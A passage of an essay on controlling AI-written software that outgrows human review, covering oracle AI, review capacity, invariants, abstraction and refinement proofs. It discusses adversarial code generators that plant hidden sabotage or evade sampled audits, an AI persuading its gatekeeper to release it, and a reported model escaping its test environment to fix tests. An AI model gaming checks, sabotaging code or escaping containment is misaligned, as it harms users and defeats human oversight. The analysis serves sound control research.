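# How to govern an AI that writes more software than people can review

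## What is a code-writing oracle, and why is it a control problem?

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that acts only by answering questions. It affects the world only through the people who read its answers and decide what to do with them. A code-writing oracle answers with programs. Someone asks for software to reconcile invoices or run a pump, the AI returns the text of a program, and a person or organisation decides whether to run it.

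People used to make that decision by reading the code, or by trusting a colleague who had read it. AI now writes more code than anyone can read, so something else has to constrain what the unread programs do. Options include mathematical proofs, automatic tests, other AIs acting as reviewers, and fixed limits on the running program. How far we can rely on any of them depends on what we assume about the AI, and researchers were debating those assumptions well before AIs could write useful software.

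### An AI that only answers

The wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The main early study, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012), examined oracles because making a superintelligent system safe in general had proved harder than expected. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* compares the oracle with the genie, which carries out a command and then waits for another, and the sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own. Grace's summary, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), includes the practical case for the oracle: anyone prepared to lock a genie in a strong physical box might do better to ask it for blueprints instead of actions.

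A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, adds that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build a "safe" autonomous AI around different values, but they would all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. That description is far shorter than a full account of any group's values, which suggests that a safe oracle is much easier to build than a safe autonomous AI, though the paper concedes that this inference is loose.

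The paper is more pessimistic about the people outside the box. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI in informal experiments and talked the human gatekeeper into releasing it in three out of five attempts. An oracle might also provide brilliant technology containing undetectable "poison pills". The paper mentions this risk in passing, about inventions in general, but for software it is nearly the whole concern.

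Most of the proposed precautions work by narrowing the answer or by removing the incentive to slant it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worked out one of each. Their low-bandwidth oracle picks from a short list of answers that people already believe to be safe, in the extreme case "yes" or "no". Their counterfactual oracle may answer at length, but it earns a reward only in rare "erasure" events, when no human ever sees the answer and an automatic system grades it instead. Write *E* for erasure, *F* for the quantity in question and *o* for the oracle's answer. The reward is then

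R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule that pays best, on average, for an honest estimate. The oracle does best by answering with the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Manipulating a reader earns nothing, because the reward is zero whenever there is a reader.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit of the company it was about. The network learned to predict what each profit would be if its prediction were not published, so its error fell to zero when the prediction was erased and stayed above zero when it was published.

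### Why programs strain the idea

These precautions don't suit programs well. In one illustration, Armstrong and O'Rourke suppose that messages of up to five bits are safe, which allows 32 possible answers. A small program of ten kilobytes is 80,000 bits long. They also warn that two answers that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, and people build software by combining parts. For example, one module might read the customer file, another might send email, and a third might connect them.

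The counterfactual design is hard to apply to code for a different reason. It needs a question precise enough for a machine to grade the answer, and a grader that the answer cannot manipulate. A machine can grade a profit forecast by comparing two numbers. To grade a program, it must either run the program, which exposes the grader to the code, or reason about it, which requires a full statement of what the program is supposed to do. The companion paper's suggestion of exhaustively testing a random thousand of the oracle's answers is also usually infeasible for code, since even one program may accept more inputs than anyone could try.

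A more basic problem is that the distinction between a tool and an agent nearly disappears when the output is a program. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes a definition by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who proposed "tool AI" in 2011 as something similar to an oracle. A tool calculates which action would score best on some measure and summarises the calculation for a person, while an agent makes the same calculation and then executes the action. Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which displays a route and leaves the driving to the user. With a program, the text shown to the user is also what carries out the action, so the user only has to decide to run it.

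After that the program produces effects, which are changes outside itself such as a disk write, a payment or a network message. It can keep doing so for years, on inputs that did not exist when someone requested the program. It can also write and run further programs, so one approved answer can lead to many that nobody requested or saw. In the extreme case, a user asks an oracle for the code of an autonomous agent, and the answer, once running, is a genie or a sovereign. According to Grace's summary, Bostrom thought that each kind of AI can more or less emulate the others.

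An unread program can cause trouble through an ordinary mistake. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) describes a developer whose copy of Vendetect, a tool that analyses code repositories, crashed on launch. The developer asked Anthropic's model Claude for help, and Claude blamed a complicated recursive function and submitted a long change to repair it. The reviewer, who had written that function months before, found the explanation plausible and confirmed that the crash was gone, but the tool's output was now empty. The change would have passed a check for crashes, and a tired reviewer might have approved it too.

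In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) distinguish an all-purpose superintelligent oracle from a "domain-specific" one, a component that a larger system queries for one sort of task, such as algebra. They expect flaws in a domain-specific oracle to be fairly harmless within its own domain but possibly dangerous once it becomes part of a more general system. A code-writing oracle is hard to classify this way. It produces only programs, but programs run banks and power stations, so its domain has no obvious limit.

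### Do oracles stay oracles?

A long-standing objection is that nobody will keep an AI in the answering role for long. Gwern's economic argument for this rests on Amdahl's law. If human oversight takes up a share *h* of a process's time, speeding up everything else makes the process at most 1/h times faster. A trading firm whose human supervisor accounts for half the delay can at most double its speed, while a rival that removes the supervisor can go faster. Gwern adds that the human's contribution may decay. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer assistance, humans at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 human errors, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

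Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which experiments to run will learn more than one limited to what people give it. An agent can also always choose not to act, so with enough experience to learn when not to, it should do at least as well as a tool. Programming illustrates this argument well, because a model that can compile and run its drafts gets error messages that a model limited to answering questions never does.

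*Tools want to become agents*, by the oracle researcher Stuart Armstrong, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. If a tool must find the most effective plan using its owner's resources, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan will often put the AI in charge. This could easily happen in software, where the most effective program for running a warehouse may well be one that calls the AI for every decision. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* disputes that the distinction between tools and agents adds much safety, because an AI that searches for good plans needs the same careful engineering whether or not it carries them out.

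Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which is on Gwern's own reading list, argues the opposite, that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. In coding, however, the market has favored agents, as Gwern argued it would. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* points out that AI laboratories build agents because their users want them, and it describes OpenAI's model o1 breaking out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Even in the Vendetect episode, Claude went beyond answering and filed the bug report and the proposed change itself.

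The strict oracle is therefore an ideal that real systems only partly match. In ordinary practice, there is still a gap between when an AI finishes a program and when that program gets real data and real powers. At Trail of Bits, a person stood between those two steps. The oracle model remains useful as long as someone or something there can refuse to let the program proceed. When an agent runs its own drafts as it works, there is no such gap for those drafts, so they need some confinement of their own.

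### The writer and the written

Both the AI that writes the software and the programs it writes need to be controlled. The older literature is nearly all about controlling the AI, by confining it to a box, resetting it after each question, or trying to shape its motives. The methods in the following sections mostly govern the programs.

The program is in some ways the easier target. It is a fixed text. Engineers can copy it, run it twice from the same starting point and prove theorems about it, none of which requires knowing what the AI was trying to do. Persuasion also matters less. An oracle can offer a gatekeeper the world, but it has nothing to offer a proof checker. (It can still influence a human reviewer through the explanation that comes with the code, as the Vendetect reviewer found.)

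Governing the program leaves some risks unaddressed. Bostrom warned that an oracle working exactly as intended could give its operator illegitimate power, and checking that a program does what its operator wants doesn't help if the operator wants something bad. The separation also weakens when the program calls an AI model while running, because part of its behaviour is then not in the program's text.

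### Five terms and a prepaid card

The methods share a small vocabulary. Take as an example a program for a prepaid card with two operations, topping up and paying.

A *specification* states what a program must and must not do, separately from how it does it. For the card, it might say that paying an amount reduces the balance by that amount if the balance covers it, and otherwise changes nothing. A payment of −5 would satisfy this specification but raise the balance by 5. *The Specification Spectrum* describes a simple fix for this kind of gap, a data type called PositiveInt whose values must be greater than zero. If amounts have that type, code that breaks the rule does not compile.

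An *invariant* is a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. For a prepaid card, "the balance is never below zero" is an invariant because a new card starts at zero, topping up adds a positive amount, and a payment goes through only if the balance covers it. We therefore know the condition holds after a million operations without tracing them. An AI can also propose invariants. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* reports on CODE-AUGUR, a 2026 system in which a language model writes explicit invariants into existing code and a fuzzer tries to violate them by generating huge numbers of inputs.

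An *abstraction* describes a component by its interface and promised behaviour and hides its internals. The shop's till depends only on the card's two operations and their promised behaviour. The balance could be stored in a file or a database, and an AI could rewrite that part every night without anyone re-reading the till's code.

An *executable check* is any program that accepts or rejects code automatically. One example is a test that puts 10 on the card, tries to pay 15 and rejects the code unless the balance is still 10. Fuzzers are also executable checks, as are linters, which scan code for suspicious patterns. Software testers call these checks "test oracles", a term unrelated to oracle AI. Regehr's *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* aims to use them to remove as many of the AI's opportunities for failure as possible. Regehr's example is a C compiler that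 Claude wrote. It contained bugs that Regehr thinks two existing tools for stress-testing compilers would have kept out if they had been part of the testing loop. It also contained elaborate, plausible-looking optimisation passes that made very little difference to the code it produced.

The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold. Suppose engineers formally verify the card program, which means obtaining a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification on every input the specification covers. The guarantee still depends on the specification, the proof checker, the compiler and the processor. If the compiler mistranslates the card program, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply to the code that runs.

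### What to assume about the generator

A check that is enough for an honest but careless programmer may be worthless against a saboteur. The same is true of an AI that writes code, and three assumptions about the AI cover most of the possibilities.

A *fallible* generator makes mistakes, such as failing to handle a negative payment. Its errors occur independently of what reviewers check, so reviewers can estimate its error rate by sampling. If they thoroughly examine 1,000 randomly chosen programs and find no bad ones, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 of its programs are bad.

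A *check-gaming* generator satisfies the check but not the intent behind it. If the test attempts a payment of 15 from a balance of 10, the generator writes code that refuses only payments of exactly 15. Its failures are concentrated in cases the checks miss, so a good test score is no longer evidence that the code works in untested cases. However, it exploits a gap only when that helps it pass, not to cause harm.

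An *adversarial* generator tries to cause harm. Its card program might work normally until a chosen date and then empty every account. Checking a random sample offers little protection. If the AI plants one harmful program in every 10,000, a random sample of a thousand will miss all of them about nine times in ten, and a million programs will contain a hundred harmful ones. The companion paper on oracles adds that testers must choose their sample after the AI has answered, because an AI that can work out which answers they will examine may answer those differently.

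Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle with at least one available output that leads to its escape, and reasoned that a solution for this case also covers the easier ones. That reasoning is sound where a solution can be proved. If a proof shows that every program passing a check has some property, then any passing program the AI picks has that property, whatever the AI's reasons for picking it. But assuming the worst everywhere would also mean giving up methods that take little effort and work well against ordinary mistakes, which are surely the most common problem today. It is more useful to ask which of the three generators each method withstands.

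Reviewers often cannot tell from the code alone which kind of generator wrote it. The Vendetect patch removed the crash but also lost the output. A fallible generator could have written it by misreading the function, and a check-gaming one could have written the same lines because people had complained only about the crash.

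## How much AI-written code can people review?

When people wrote the code, a team could review every program before running it, because its members wrote only about as much as they could read. AI has increased the amount of code without adding people to review it.

### The volume

LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported on Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) says that Claude's share of the company's code was over 90% in September and that each engineer now contributes 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If reviewing one engineer's daily output took 20 minutes in 2024, reviewing it with the same care would now take 15 hours.

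Most of the increase is recent. The Decoder reported that in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If the two multiples measure the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in about three months.

Percentages like these depend on what the company counts. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier 90% claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It estimated that AI was then writing about half of the lines that engineers merged into the company's lasting code, and that the share approached 90% only if the count included code such as single-use scripts. Those scripts matter for review because even a script that runs once can delete a database, and people are probably less likely to read it than code they plan to keep.

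The rewrite of Bun shows how much code AI can write in a single project. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and Anthropic bought it in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel for 11 days, writing about 1,300 lines a minute at peak, and the finished change added 1,009,272 lines. Sumner, who created Bun and now works for Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

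GitHub did something similar with the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, puts the result at 800,000 lines of production Rust. The work took about 14.5 weeks and went through 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). (A pull request is a proposed change that waits for someone's approval before it joins the main code.)

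Both projects were unusual, but output has grown in ordinary work too. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a survey of practitioners in which one participant's weekly output rose from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000.

### Hours

If a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour, or one line every nine seconds, a million lines take 2,500 hours. The true rate varies with the code and with how carefully the person reads. The table applies the assumed rate to four cases. The last is dotnet/runtime, the core of Microsoft's .NET platform, where Microsoft reported on ten months of changes by its Copilot agent.

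| Code | Lines added | Hours to read once | Full-time readers needed to keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun port, 11 days | 1,009,272 | 2,523 | 40 |
| Copilot runtime, 14.5 weeks | 800,000 | 2,000 | 3.4 |
| One practitioner's week | 10,000–20,000 | 25–50 | 0.6–1.3 |
| Copilot agent in dotnet/runtime, ten months | 95,000 | 238 | 0.14 |

The last column assumes a 40-hour week with no other duties. The conclusion about Bun doesn't depend much on the reading rate. Someone who read four times as fast would still need about 630 hours, and it would take ten such people to keep up. The figures leave out the original Zig code, which a reviewer of a translation also has to read.

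Reading all of Copilot's runtime would have taken three or four full-time readers, which is not many for a company of GitHub's size. Even so, Jovanović (2026) writes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no human read all 800,000 lines, although teammates did review the work. Cost is one plausible reason. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, reading everything once would have cost $200,000, compared with the roughly $120,000 that Jovanović reports for the AI. A full reading of Bun would have taken over 40% of the time that Sumner's three engineers would have needed to write it by hand, assuming each works 2,000 hours a year. An organisation that insisted on complete reading would therefore give up much of what it gained from using AI.

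Most places don't hire the extra reviewers, so changes wait. Another practitioner in the survey that Ferris and Bonilla cite said pull requests were piling up because the AI produced them faster than people could review them. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) quotes a systematic review as finding that review times on AI-assisted work rose by "up to 91%" while overall delivery stayed flat.

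That figure appears to come from a 2025 report by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams and so benefits when managers worry about bottlenecks. "Up to" also makes it the top of a range rather than a typical result. And review time in such data may include the days a change waits for someone to open it, so a 91% rise wouldn't mean that reviewers spent 91% longer reading. They could even be reading less carefully while the queue grew.

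Human review still seems to work as a filter when changes are small. Copilot's agent opened 878 pull requests in dotnet/runtime over the ten months, and Microsoft merged 535. The other 343 include any still open, so the rejection rate is unclear, but reviewers evidently did not approve everything. The merged changes averaged roughly 180 lines, which would take under half an hour to read at the assumed rate. GitHub's 128 pull requests for the Copilot runtime averaged about 6,250 lines if they contained the whole port, and each would take nearly 16 hours to read.

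### Understanding one large change

Even with unlimited hours, a reviewer may not be able to judge a large change. As a change gets larger, the number of ways its parts could interfere with each other grows faster than the number of lines to read. A change to 10 files contains 45 pairs of files, and a change to 189 files contains 17,766. Most pairs are unrelated, but the reviewer has to work out which ones are related. A reviewer who spends the same time per line on both changes will therefore probably miss more in the larger one.

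The 189 files come from Abenhaïm, who works alone on a coding agent of about 718,000 lines and used the agent to change its own code. Closing a panel used to end whatever the AI was generating in it. Abenhaïm wanted the work to continue in the background and reappear when the user reopened the panel, but much of the existing code assumed that the panel would stay open. The agent's first plan listed 110 files. After the agent had checked the plan against the existing code 14 times, the list had grown to 160, and the finished change touched 189. So at the start, neither the developer nor the agent knew which files a reviewer would need to look at.

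Nobody read the resulting code. Instead, the agent compared it with the written plan 17 times, in a fresh session each time, and made 116 corrections. The first pass produced 10 corrections and the fifth only two, but later passes produced another 62, including 10 on the fifteenth. Some of those may have repaired damage from earlier corrections. Still, the results suggest that one pass that finds few problems is weak evidence that a large change is sound. They don't measure what a person would catch, because an AI did the reviewing. Abenhaïm saw no bugs in about thirty later sessions of use, which is encouraging, but this is the tool developer's own report on a single task.

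Bun's port from Zig to Rust shows how reviewers can miss a mistake even when they read the code that contains it. Sumner reviewed the port partly by reading "a lot of the code" with the Zig and Rust versions side by side, and partly by checking that AI reviewers were catching differences between them. The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and then broke), all of which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently, which is hard to catch by comparing the two versions. In one case, the original program added a file to a list inside an "assert", a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig always runs the code inside an assert. The Rust compiler removes the counterpart used in the port from the released version of the program, along with the code inside it, so the file was never added to the list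 and a feature for reloading web pages broke.

Nineteen regressions in a million lines is not many, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. But Bun was a favourable case for review, because the team already understood the old program and the new one was supposed to do the same things in the same way. New software has no earlier version to compare against, and the reviewer has to work out what each part is for.

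Using AI to write code may also leave people less able to review it. Ferris and Bonilla cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but reduced their understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when the participants later had to extend the program without the agent. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) summarises a more reassuring experiment by Borg and colleagues with 151 professional developers. AI assistance cut the median completion time by 30.7%, and other developers who then modified the code without AI did about as well with it as with code written unaided. The two results are compatible because Borg and colleagues tested whether the code was harder for a newcomer to work on, while Balepur and colleagues tested how well the person who had used the AI understood it. In the past,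 someone who had written a program could usually explain it to a reviewer, but someone who wrote it with AI may not be able to.

Better tools solve only part of this problem. *Rendering huge pull requests in the GitHub Copilot app* (Gimeno, 2026) describes how GitHub rebuilt its display of code changes so that it could open a pull request with a million lines and hundreds of comments. Reading that many lines at the assumed rate would still take more than a year of full-time work.

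### Attention when most changes are fine

A reviewer who has enough time and understands the code may still stop paying attention. Suppose one AI-written change in 200 has a serious fault, and a reviewer sees ten changes a day. The reviewer will see a faulty one about once every 20 working days. Someone who approved everything unread would make the right decision 99.5% of the time, and for weeks at a time their record would look the same as a careful colleague's.

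Review gets harder in one respect as the AI improves, because reviewers get less practice at recognising faults. If the fault rate falls from one in 200 changes to one in 2,000, a reviewer who checks ten changes a day will see a bad one about once every 200 working days. The total number of faults can still rise, because 45 times as many changes at a tenth of the fault rate contain four and a half times as many faults.

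Some faults take more alertness than expertise to catch. When Claude ported Bun's code for storing long filenames, it set one limit to 64 instead of the original 2,048 and left a comment saying the number was a stand-in until a later phase of the work. The stand-in reached users even though, according to Sumner, two AI reviewers had checked every line Claude wrote. It reduced the number of filenames the program could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects ran into that limit.

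An organisation can measure how attentive its reviewers are by planting mistakes. The operator of the healthcare software that Ferris and Bonilla studied checked its automatic tests in a similar way, by recreating known failures to see whether the tests would catch them. A team could slip 30 changes with known faults into the review queue over a few months, make sure that none of them can reach the live system, and count how many the reviewers reject. Seeing bad changes more often may also help keep reviewers alert. However, the result applies only to the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. A fallible AI will probably make many mistakes of familiar kinds, but an adversarial one would look for a kind that the reviewers had never seen.

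### Choosing what to read

People who cannot read all the code can read a sample. One working week of review covers 16,000 lines, or 1.6% of Bun's million lines. If each of the 19 known regressions were confined to one place in the code, a random sample of that size would contain 0.3 of them on average, so most likely none. Reviewing a sample can help estimate a fallible generator's error rate, but it removes hardly any of the faults.

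Another option is to review what the program does. The healthcare operator in Ferris and Bonilla's study had no formal training in software engineering and could not have checked the code line by line. The operator approved each plan, tried the new feature on a private copy of the system, and decided whether to release it. This worked well for pages and workflows that a person could see and try, but not for hidden properties, such as whether a backup could be restored. For those, the operator depended on accurate reports from other software.

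Review is also easier when a tool can rule out a whole class of faults in most of the code. Rust's compiler does this for memory errors, such as using memory after the program has released it. Such errors had caused many of Bun's crashes. The compiler rejects code that could cause them, except inside blocks the programmer has marked "unsafe". By Sumner's count, those blocks hold about 27,000 of Bun's roughly 780,000 lines of Rust. A reviewer looking for memory errors could read those blocks in about 68 hours, but would also need to check some of the surrounding code, because an unsafe block may rely on it. The compiler did not catch the page-reloading bug, because that bug broke none of its rules.

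## How can an invariant stand in for reading the code?

Rust's compiler can rule out memory errors in code nobody has read, but it applies the same rules to every program and has none about what a payroll system or a web server should do. An invariant lets a team add its own rule, such as "no account balance is ever negative". Once the team has shown that every step the program can take preserves the rule, it holds regardless of the program's length or author.

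Alan Turing suggested the method in 1949, according to the lecture slides *Software Specification*. Programmers would attach definite assertions to their routines, and someone else could then check the assertions one at a time. The correctness of the whole routine would follow from those checks.

### Assertions before and after

*Assigning Meanings to Programs* (Floyd, 1967) turned this into a proof method for flowcharts. The programmer writes a proposition on each arrow. For each command, someone proves that if the proposition on the arrow leading in is true before the command runs, the one on the arrow leading out is true afterward. If the first proposition is true when the program starts, every later one is true when the program reaches it, by induction on the number of commands executed. Each proof concerns a single command, so nobody has to trace the program through all its possible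 runs.

Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), applied the idea to program text and introduced the notation

P {Q} R

which means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition and R is the postcondition. Three of Hoare's rules do most of the work:

- For R to be true after the assignment x := f, R must already be true with f written in place of x. For example, if x must be at least 0 after x := x − 30, then x must be at least 30 before it.
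- If one piece of code leads from P to M, and the next leads from M to R, then running them in order leads from P to R.
- If the body of a loop preserves P every time it runs, then P is still true when the loop ends, and the loop's condition is false.

P in the loop rule is an invariant. Hoare's example is a program that divides x by y by repeated subtraction. It starts with a remainder r equal to x and a quotient q equal to 0. While r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The invariant is x = r + y × q. When the program divides 17 by 5, r goes through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q goes through 0, 1, 2 and 3, and r + 5 × q is 17 each time. When the loop stops, the invariant still holds and r is less than y, so q is the quotient and r is the remainder. The same short argument covers dividing a billion by 3, where the loop runs 333,333,333 times.

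Hoare points out that the theorem applies only if the program finishes. If y is 0, the loop subtracts 0 each time and runs forever, but the theorem is still true. To prove that a program finishes, Floyd looks for a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. In the division program, r is such a quantity if y is greater than 0.

### A ledger that always adds up to 150

The same reasoning works for a system that never stops, such as a bank's ledger. Suppose accounts A, B and C hold 100, 50 and 0, and the bank wants two rules to hold forever: the total is 150, and no balance is negative. One routine changes the balances:

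```
transfer(from, to, amount):
    if amount > 0 and balance[from] >= amount:
        balance[from] := balance[from] - amount
        balance[to]   := balance[to] + amount
```

If the condition on the first line fails, nothing changes and both rules still hold. Otherwise one assignment subtracts the amount from the total and the other adds it back, so the total is 150 − amount + amount = 150. The paying account had at least the amount, so it ends at 0 or more. The receiving account started at 0 or more and gained money, so it also ends at 0 or more.

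This proof also covers a transfer from an account to itself, because the assignments run one after the other. If the routine instead read both balances before writing either, moving 30 from an account holding 100 to itself would write 70 and then overwrite it with 130, adding 30 to the total. Someone trying to prove the invariant for that version would get stuck, because the argument works only if the accounts are different.

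The rules hold at the start, and every transfer preserves them, so by induction they hold in every reachable state, meaning every state that some sequence of transfers can produce. A system with ten operations has 10²⁰ possible sequences of twenty operations, but the induction needs only eleven proofs, one for the starting state and one for each operation.

Each operation has to finish before anything else reads the ledger. After 30 has left A and before it reaches C, the total is 120, and a program that read the balances then would find 30 missing.

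A rule can also be true in every reachable state and still fail the induction. Suppose the bank adds scheduled transfers. It checks that the amount is positive when a customer schedules one, and on the due date it checks only that the paying account has enough money. No balance can ever go negative. But the induction step has to work from any state that satisfies the rules, even one the system can never reach, and neither rule requires scheduled amounts to be positive. If the schedule contained a transfer of −60 from A to B, the check would pass because A's 100 is more than −60, and B would end up with −10. The fix is to add a third rule, that every scheduled amount is positive, and prove all three together. In large systems, much of the work is finding these supporting invariants.

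### What the total leaves open

Now suppose a customer asks the bank to move 30 from A to C. The table shows six things a program might do.

| What the program does | A | B | C | Total | Do both rules hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves 30 from A to C | 70 | 50 | 30 | 150 | Yes |
| Sends the 30 to B | 70 | 80 | 0 | 150 | Yes |
| Takes the 30 from B | 100 | 20 | 30 | 150 | Yes |
| Ignores the request | 100 | 50 | 0 | 150 | Yes |
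| Credits C without debiting A | 100 | 50 | 30 | 180 | No |
| Moves 130 from A to C | −30 | 50 | 130 | 150 | No |

The invariant excludes only programs that create money, destroy it or overdraw an account. With whole-number balances between 0 and 150, about 3.4 million combinations are possible. The two rules exclude 99.7% of them, but only one of the remaining 11,476 is what the customer asked for.

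A postcondition can rule out more errors than an invariant can. For example, it might require that a successful transfer subtract the amount from the paying account, add it to the receiving account and leave all other accounts unchanged. A routine that sent the money to the wrong account would violate this postcondition. But the postcondition would not catch a payment screen that passed the wrong account number to a correct routine. The screen therefore needs its own specification, which someone also has to get right.

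How much protection an invariant gives also depends on whether the AI writing the code is merely fallible or adversarial. The rule about the total catches many of a fallible AI's mistakes, such as a forgotten debit or a wrong sign. An adversarial AI could move all 150 into an accomplice's account without breaking either rule.

### Why the code around the ledger can stay unread

The induction covers only the operations on its list. Suppose the ledger is part of a million-line program, and some code for printing statements can also change the balances. The proof about transfers is still correct, but it no longer guarantees the total, because the printing code is not on the list. Someone would have to search the whole program for code that might change a balance.

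Data abstraction removes the need for that search. *Data Abstraction and Hierarchy* (Liskov, 1987) defines a data abstraction as a set of objects that a program can manipulate directly only through a fixed set of operations. The idea goes back to a 1974 paper by Liskov and Zilles, summarised in the slides for Liskov's talk *The Power of Abstraction*. If transfers are the only operation that can change a balance, the proof about transfers covers the entire program. A compiler can enforce this restriction without anyone reading the code. People can also enforce it by reading the code, but Liskov warns that this is error-prone and gets worse as the program changes.

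The boundaries also have to be in the right places. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a small indexing program. The program takes lines of text, rotates each line to start with each of its words in turn, and sorts the results. It would turn "trust the code" into "code trust the", "the code trust" and "trust the code". In the conventional design, each module performs one stage of the work, and the modules share the format of the text in memory. In Parnas's alternative, only one module uses that format directly, and the others call it to get a character by line, word and position. A change to how characters are packed in memory would affect every module of the conventional design but only one module of the alternative.

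Parnas also found a mistake in the alternative design. Its interface fixed the order of the rotated lines, although other modules did not need this, and so it ruled out some good implementations. The same mistake would create extra work with AI-written code, because each new version must satisfy every unnecessary guarantee in an interface, and someone must check that it does.

Liskov calls the resulting benefit locality. To decide whether a module does its job, a checker needs the module's code and specification, and the specifications of the modules it uses. The checker doesn't need the code of those other modules or the code that uses this one.

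Suppose a program has 1,000 modules of 1,000 lines, each with a 50-line interface, and each module uses five others. Checking one module means reading its 1,000 lines, its own interface and the five interfaces it uses, or 1,300 lines. That figure stays the same if the program grows to 10,000 modules. If a module is rewritten and its interface stays the same, only that module needs checking. Hoare wrote that replacing a subroutine with another that meets the same criterion of correctness is always valid.

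Checking all 1,000 modules still involves 1.3 million lines, which is more than the program contains. Locality therefore reduces how much people have to read only if a machine does the checking. People can then concentrate on the interfaces, which come to 50,000 lines in this example.

### Comparing a program with a simpler model

Engineers sometimes want a complete model of what a program may do, not just a few rules it must obey. The relation between the program and such a model is called refinement. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) defines a detailed program as implementing a simpler specification if the specification allows all of the program's externally observable behaviour. The program doesn't have to do everything the specification allows.

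The usual proof relies on a refinement mapping, a function that translates each state of the program into a state of the model. In the ledger example, the model has three balances, but the real program might store the opening balances and a log of transfers. The mapping applies the logged transfers to the opening balances. If the log contains "A to C, 30" and "B to A, 10", the corresponding balances are 80, 40 and 30.

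An engineer then proves that each step of the program corresponds either to a step the model allows or to no change in the model. Adding a valid entry to the log corresponds to a transfer. Compressing old entries to save space corresponds to no change, because the balances stay the same. By induction, the program can never show balances that the model could not reach. The total is always 150 in the model, so it is always 150 in the program too. An AI can keep redesigning the log if each new design comes with a mapping that works.

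A correct program may lack such a mapping. Abadi and Lamport give the example of a clock that displays only hours and minutes. Its specification counts seconds internally one at a time, while its implementation counts them ten at a time. The displays behave identically, but the implementation takes too few steps to match the specification's. They proved that, under certain conditions on the specifications, engineers can always make a mapping possible by adding bookkeeping variables that do not affect the visible behaviour.

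In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) applied refinement to a working operating-system kernel, the part of the system with unrestricted control of the hardware. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and its abstract specification is a third of the kernel's size when both are written in the same notation. Scheduling illustrates why the specification is shorter. The specification lets the kernel run any program thread that is ready, or none, while the implementation has to search queues of threads in order of priority and keep those queues consistent.

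Once Klein and colleagues had a machine-checked proof that the C code refines the specification, they could establish many further properties by reasoning about the specification alone. Their model also lets programs running on the kernel do anything, so the results hold whether those programs are harmless, faulty or malicious. Someone who runs unread code would want this guarantee from a kernel.

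Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, most of them interrelated, which took about 80% of the effort in the first stage of the refinement proof. An invariant about a shared data structure had to be proved for the whole kernel, because a stray memory operation anywhere might damage the structure. A kernel's parts depend on each other too much for the proof to be fully divided into separate proofs for each part.

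Later changes to the kernel varied widely in how much work they took to re-verify. Local optimisations took little, roughly in proportion to their size. Adjusting the proof for one new system call took less than a week of one person's time. But adding a new kind of single-use permission, which changed less than 5% of the code, took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort, because it broke invariants that other parts of the kernel relied on. If AI-written systems behave similarly, the number of lines an AI changes will be a poor guide to how much checking the change needs.

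### A banking simulation

Three recent projects used rules or specifications to control AI-written code that people mostly did not read. People who did the work reported all three as case studies, and none had a control, such as another team doing the same job with ordinary code review. The case studies can show that an approach is feasible, but not that it produces fewer faults than the alternatives.

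In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026), a researcher at IBM, tried the approach on a system much like the ledger above. Farchi wrote a specification for bank transfers in ordinary language with some mathematics, and ChatGPT turned it into a Python simulation with three users and six accounts. ChatGPT also proved that transfers never change the total amount of money. The simulation made random transfers and compared the totals before and after each one.

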